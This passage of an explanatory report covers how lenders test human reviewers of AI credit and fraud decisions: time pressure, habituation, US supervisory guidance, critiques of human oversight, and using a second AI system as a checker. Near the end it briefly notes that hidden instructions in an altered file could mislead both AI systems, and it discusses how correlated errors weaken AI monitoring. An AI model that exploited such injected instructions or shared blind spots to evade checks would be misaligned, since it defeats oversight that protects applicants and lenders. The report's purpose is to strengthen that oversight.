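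Tests should also include the time pressure that reviewers face in practice, because a screen that works when they have plenty of time could still fail during a surge. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), when people had plenty of time, seeing the AI's answer before rather than after making their own judgment did not significantly change their accuracy or overreliance on the AI. Under time pressure, the order did affect how much they overrelied on it.

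### How reliance changes with repeated exposure

A reviewer's performance in the first week with a new model may be a poor guide to their performance in the sixth month. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms dealt with this problem. They propose measuring four effects, which the example lender could estimate from results like these invented ones.

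| Reviewer's experience of the model's score | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Has never seen it | 70% |
| Sees it for the first time in month six | 78% |
| Has seen it on every case since month one | 72% |
| Saw it until month five, then lost it | 66% |

The immediate effect of the score is a gain of eight percentage points. As reviewers get used to the score, they lose six of those points (the habituation effect), leaving a gain of two after six months. Reviewers who have relied on the score also do four points worse without it than those who never had it (the skilling effect), which matters to a lender that expects its reviewers to take over when the system fails.

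To estimate all four effects, the lender would randomly assign reviewers to schedules. Some would always see the score, some would never see it, and others would start or stop seeing it at different times. Wang and Baiocchi call this a stepped double wedge design. It needs at least two reviewers for each period of the trial, so the example lender's six could cover only three periods, with one person on each schedule. Differences between the reviewers would then hide the effects. A bank with hundreds of reviewers could run the trial properly.

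A common alternative is to randomize, case by case, whether a reviewer sees the score. This is efficient, but no reviewer is then fully used to the score or completely unexposed to it. Wang and Baiocchi prove that the estimate of the score's effect is biased if reviewers steadily improve or steadily get worse as they see more scores. In simple mathematical examples, the bias appears whether reviewers grow too trusting, begin to ignore the model, or learn when to rely on it.

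The paper offers a method and simulations, so it doesn't measure how quickly loan reviewers change. It also assumes the model stays fixed during the trial. If a lender retrains its model halfway through, the lender can't tell whether the reviewers changed or the recommendations did. But even a small lender can repeat its seeded cases every few months. If the results get worse, it can talk to the reviewers, since the results alone won't show whether they have become too trusting or have stopped looking at the score.

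### What supervisors expect

American bank supervisors expect large banks to test their models, but they have set few specific tests for the people who review individual loans. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), sound practice includes "effective challenge", in which objective experts analyse a model critically and have the independence and standing to get it changed. Banks should also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened. Where a model's design depends heavily on expert judgment, the analysis helps to evaluate that judgment too. A lender could sensibly apply outcomes analysis to reviewers' overrides as well.

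The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. A bank can still face action if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

The agencies' guidance on model risk also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which they describe as new and rapidly changing. It therefore covers an ordinary credit model but not a language model that drafts credit memos. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* approves of dropping rules that didn't fit language models but criticises the agencies for not replacing them. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank monitors and tests these systems.

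By June, regulators had started asking about AI in routine bank examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI in general, following an executive order. The framework covers credit decisions and fraud detection and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The level of control may rise with the consequences of a failure, and the OCC notes that a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated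 one that only drafts internal documents.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC looks at whether people who monitor a running system have the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, not just average performance. A separate part of the framework concerns evidence that controls keep working, and results from seeded cases would be good evidence of this. But the framework doesn't create new requirements for banks.

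The advocacy group Better Markets says the OCC ignored the risk of unfair lending when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026)). Banks must still comply with fair-lending law, but an examiner who relies only on the OCC's guidance might not ask how outcomes differ between groups.

Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes the Bank of England's February discussions with regulated firms. Participants felt that AI agents were challenging the idea of a human in the loop, and firms wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Much of this came from the firms, which have an interest in lighter review, but the article presents it as an admission by regulators.

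### When the review fails

The lender should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. It might require reviewers to catch at least half of the planted forgeries while wrongly suspecting no more than 10% of honest applicants. It can then use the pattern of errors to help decide what to change.

| Test result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers rarely object, but d′ is steady | Too little time, or pressure to agree | Send fewer cases or change targets |
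| d′ is low even with enough time | Reviewers lack the information they need | Redesign the screen and get data from the source |
| Results worsen over several months | Habituation | Retrain reviewers and show the score on fewer cases |
| d′ stays low after a redesign | People can't detect this kind of error | Decide automatically and check the model more closely |

Referring fewer cases to reviewers is the easiest change to try. If the example lender stopped referring the 300 credit cases where reviewers were least useful, it would free 150 hours a month, or seven and a half extra minutes for each of the other 1,200 referrals. It should then run the seeded cases again to see whether reviewers are more willing to object.

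A redesign should start by finding out why reviewers miss the errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between clues reviewers don't see in time and clues they see but don't notice. For example, more training won't help an underwriter whose screen doesn't show the payslip.

If neither change works, automatic decisions may be better than a review that adds only delay. The lender then has to meet the legal duties of automation, including human review for applicants entitled to it. It should spend some of the savings on the model checks described earlier, such as comparing outcomes between groups and testing each new version on old applications.

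### The argument that oversight legitimises flawed systems

Some critics think requiring human review can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021, revised 2022) argues that people generally can't do what these policies require. But the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency adopts a system it should have rejected. When the system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can shift the blame to the person who was supposed to catch the error. A lender could similarly assure a regulator that someone checks every refusal, even if that person confirms 60 an hour.

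Green proposes replacing this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would review the justification through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead.

In the lending studies, some reviewers with better information and real authority improved on a model's decisions. This answers the claim that people can't do the job, but not the claim about legitimacy, since a lender could cite those studies to defend a review that is nothing like the ones studied. Green's solution is harder to apply to a private company, because a lender doesn't put its credit model to a public vote. The closest equivalents are examinations by supervisors and public consultation on rules such as Colorado's. But any lender can adopt its first stage and test reviewers before relying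 on them.

Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason for review. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues, though not in response to Green, that research on oversight concentrates on the person operating the system and neglects the person affected by it, who needs room to question and reshape the decision. An applicant may value the chance to explain a bad year to a reviewer, even if reviewers are no more accurate than the model on average. But that chance is worth little unless the reviewer can change the result.

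The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) repeats Green's practical objection that overseers "have many cases to review" on a tight schedule. This is a good reason to reject untested review, but a weaker reason against giving a few trained people enough time for cases where they have shown they can help.

### Having a second AI system do the checking

A second AI system could check the first to ease the shortage of time. Shaping Tomorrow reports that members of IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, are experimenting with "AI as a judge", and that concern is growing about who controls such systems and who is accountable for them. Certavixx Technologies, a technology supplier, told the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, that human oversight can become routine approval even before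 the volume of work makes continuous monitoring impractical.

A second system could read all 10,000 of the example lender's monthly applications, including the 85% that no person sees. It would help more if its mistakes differed from those of the fraud screen, which misses 20 of 100 frauds. If the second system also catches 80% and its mistakes are unrelated to the screen's, four frauds escape both. If the same forgeries tend to get past both systems, so that the second catches only half of those 20, ten escape. Two systems that use the same language model or read the same altered document are likely to share mistakes, and hidden instructions in a file could affect both. The second system should therefore get its data from another source, such as the employer's payroll provider.

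The checker would also add to analysts' work. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it would flag about 470 additional honest applications a month, which would take analysts 157 hours to investigate. If the lender let the checker refuse those applicants without human review, the false alarms would become wrongful refusals. A second AI system also does not count as human involvement under the laws that require it.

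AI reviewers are much easier to test than people. A lender can run 1,000 seeded frauds past an AI reviewer overnight, and if it catches 60% of them, its true catch rate for frauds of that type is probably between 57% and 63%. The reviewer's developers shouldn't see the test cases in advance, and the lender should rerun the test whenever the supplier updates the model. The lender also needs people to keep adding new kinds of forgery to the test, because a reviewer that performs well on last year's frauds may miss newer ones.
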